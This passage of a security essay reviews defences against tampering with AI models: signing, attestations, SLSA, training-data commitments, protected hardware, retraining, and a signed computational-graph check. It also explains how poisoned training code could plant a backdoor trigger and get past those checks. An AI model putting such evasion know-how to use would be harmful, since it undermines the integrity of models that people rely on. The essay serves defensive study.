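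A signature also protects only the files it covers. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, publishers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and metadata, which people often edit later. The attack described in that paper fails if the publisher signs the whole bundle and the user checks the signature when the model runs. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format for signing a whole bundle. It lists a hash for every file, including settings and tokenizers, and one signature covers the list.

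Legitimate changes such as fine-tuning or quantising also invalidate a model's signature, because they produce new weights that the original developer has not signed. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that each party in the chain, including services that quantise models, needs a way to vouch for its own contribution. Someone who downloads a volunteer's quantised model would then have to trust both the volunteer and the developer.

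### Who signs models, and who checks

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 2% of its models use this option. By contrast, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

These signatures are checked less often than one might expect. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares each download with a checksum, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user. A checksum catches a damaged download but does not stop an attacker who can replace both the model and the checksum.

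*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026) still described signature enforcement at download as manual. One tool, which Red Hat includes in a product, checks a model's signature before a program on a Kubernetes cluster starts. It applies only to programs that an administrator has labelled, so if the administrator forgets the label, the tool doesn't check the signature.

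### Attestations for libraries

The libraries used to train a model can have signed records too. Since November 2024, PyPI has accepted attestations that link a package file to the source repository, workflow and exact version of the code that produced it. PyPI (2024) verifies each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail. It had found that many of the older PGP signatures on the site could not be verified. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) notes that projects already using Trusted Publishing probably won't need to change anything to produce attestations.

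Users still have to trust the repository and the workflow, because malicious releases can have valid attestations, as some Ultralytics releases did. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* counts that incident as a success for attestations, which is fair if the aim is to help investigators trace an attack, but the attestations did not protect anyone who installed those releases.

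A missing attestation can be a warning only if the project normally publishes them. When attestations became generally available, just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects published them, according to Sigstore. Roughly 20% of all uploads in 2025 used Trusted Publishing. Attestations normally depend on it, so the share of uploads with attestations was probably no higher.

### Build levels

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for judging how far to trust the record of a build. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what such a record contains: the identity of the build service, its instructions and parameters, environment variables, and hashes of the dependencies.

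*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the four levels of the 2021 version, which range from a basic record to a sealed build with review by two people. Version 1.0 has three build levels. Level 1 requires a record, and level 2 requires a hosted build service that signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps.

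The framework could apply to models, since training resembles a build. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the training code to source code, the data to dependencies and the trained model to the finished package. At level 3, a malicious library could not easily forge the training record because it could not reach the signing key. The library could still plant a backdoor in the model, and the record would accurately list the library's hash.

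That list becomes useful once somebody discovers the malware. If a model's training record includes Lightning 2.6.2, the company knows to throw that model away. Without records, it would have to work out from memory and old logs which models it trained on the affected days. None of these works measures the overhead of keeping such records for training runs or how many companies keep them.

SLSA also does not cover how a package reaches the user. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that a signed file looks the same whichever package index delivers it. The shop therefore still needs a rule for where each package may come from.

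### Inventories of software and data

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. A version for AI can also list the datasets and models used to build a new model. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that CycloneDX is now the standard ECMA-424.

These lists are statements by the publisher. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats document a model's history without any cryptographic check. A publisher can dishonestly leave out a dataset or unknowingly list a malicious library.

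Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a more checkable record of the training data. The trainer hashes every example into a Merkle tree and publishes only the final hash, which commits the trainer to that exact collection. The trainer can later prove that a particular example is or isn't in the tree. To prove absence, the trainer shows that the place where the example would have to be is empty. A secret key determines the places, so that the proof gives away nothing about the other examples. (The checking procedure printed in the paper swaps the tests for presence and absence, apparently by mistake.)

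Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to make or check. If the shop had committed to its 200,000 requests before an intruder added 250 more, the final hash would no longer match and the shop could find the additions. A commitment made afterwards would include the poisoned requests. An attack through the loss function would leave the hash unchanged because the attack does not change the stored data. Meiklejohn and colleagues also acknowledge that the commitment does not prove that the training used this data.

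### Training on protected hardware

One way to close that gap is to train inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer whose memory other programs cannot read or change. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. If the training program also hashes its data, an outsider can check which program ran and which data it read. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it for future work, so they have no figures for how much it would slow training.

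The outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and everything in the approved software. Protected hardware would keep out an intruder who controls the rest of the machine. But a malicious library in the lock file would be inside the protected area with the training data, and the hardware would sign its hash along with the others.

Sharif's draft goes further and proposes a chain of signed statements linking the training data to each answer the model gives. The draft is one person's proposal, and it states no production system yet signs individual answers this way.

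Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a trainer prove that a model came from a given program and dataset without revealing the data or requiring trust in the hardware. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no such system that worked for large models with proofs of reasonable size and speed. Such a proof would also be valid if the program contained the attacker's code.

### Repeating the training

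The shop could instead train the model twice and compare the results. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in which the trainer gives a verifier a transcript of the training to check. The verifier needs the whole dataset, so most outsiders couldn't use the method, but a second team at the same company could.

If training were exactly repeatable, retraining a model and comparing hashes of the two sets of weights would expose a hand-edited weight or a label changed in the kernel's memory. Graphics cards make exact repetition difficult because they split a long sum among thousands of processors, and the partial results can arrive in a different order on each run. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different total, as it does in compiled models. The next training step then starts from slightly different weights, and over thousands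 of steps the difference can grow until two runs without tampering have clearly different weights but nearly the same accuracy.

Different graphics cards and library versions also use different methods for the same calculation. PyTorch has a setting that uses repeatable methods where they exist, but these are often slower, and results may still differ on other hardware or with another version. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give this variability as a reason training code is hard to test.

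A verifier can limit the differences between the original training run and a repeat by starting from a saved copy of the half-trained model and repeating only a short stretch. This also takes less computation than a full second run, which doubles the computation needed for training. The verifier still has to accept small differences, which leaves an attacker some room for small changes.

A second run with the same poisoned library would produce the same backdoor. To catch the library, the shop would have to use different software for the second run, but then the weights would differ even if the library were clean. The shop could compare only the two models' behaviour, and comparing it on the old requests would not reveal the backdoor.

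### The trusted computational graph

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a check for their own blind attack. When a model computes its loss, the training library records the operations in a computational graph, which it uses to calculate the gradients. The attack runs the model a second time, which adds a branch to this graph.

Under the proposed defence, an expert builds the normal graph, inspects it and signs it. The training program then compares the graph of every step with the signed one, because the attack can work even if it alters only a few steps. Counting the loss functions in the graph is not enough, because the attacker's code can compute a loss without calling the standard function.

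The defence depends on two assumptions:

- The attacker can change only the code that computes the loss. This code can use the model and the training examples but not the optimizer or the training settings.
- The attacker cannot tamper with the reference graph.

An attacker who controls the whole notebook breaks the first assumption, because code in the kernel can write to the weights directly. The signature on the reference graph might remain valid, but the attacker could replace the function that compares the graphs with one that always reports a match. Moving the comparison to another machine does not solve this, because that machine would still get its description of the graph from the compromised kernel.

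A malicious library can do the same things, even if its apparent purpose is only to draw a progress bar. Several of the other training attacks would not change the graph anyway because they act before the model runs, such as the augmentation attack that mislabels rotated images and the attack that reorders batches.

The check may fail even if both assumptions hold, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they know of no efficient way to get around it while preserving the model's accuracy. In the transformers library, the function that computes the loss also receives the requests and their labels. Malicious code there could add the trigger to a few requests in the batch, change their labels to "pay" and run the model once as usual. The graph would look normal because it does not record where the examples came from. The attacker would lose the automatic balancing of the two losses, but mixing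 in mislabelled examples was enough for Rance and colleagues. The check therefore helps against one form of the attack but is a weak defence against poisoned training code in general.

### Safer file formats

Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's program. Trail of Bits recommends the safetensors format instead. It stores arrays of numbers with their names and shapes, so loading the weights does not run such a program.

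A safetensors file can still contain backdoored or hand-edited weights. It also doesn't protect the model's architecture code, its chat template or the library that loads it. Conversion to a safer format can be attacked too. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite an attack on a service that converts models for users.

### What laws and official guidance ask for

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and "model poisoning", which here means manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The article does not mention poisoned training code, but its general requirement seems broad enough to cover it.

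According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The refund model probably would not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires manufacturers to take care when they use third-party components, and to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level dependencies. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. A list that met only this minimum could omit most of a machine learning project's dependencies, because most are transitive, meaning that other dependencies bring them in. LiteLLM reached FutureSearch's machine this way, so such a list could have left it out.

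Guidance from the United States is voluntary for private companies. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the NSA, CISA and partner agencies advise organisations to track where their data comes from, sign datasets and later revisions, and use trusted computing infrastructure. NIST's *SP 800-218A* (2024) recommends verifying the integrity and origin of models, datasets and settings before using them. In 2025, the G7's cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for an AI bill of materials, a list of an AI system's components. This would make such lists easier to exchange but would not ensure that they are accurate.
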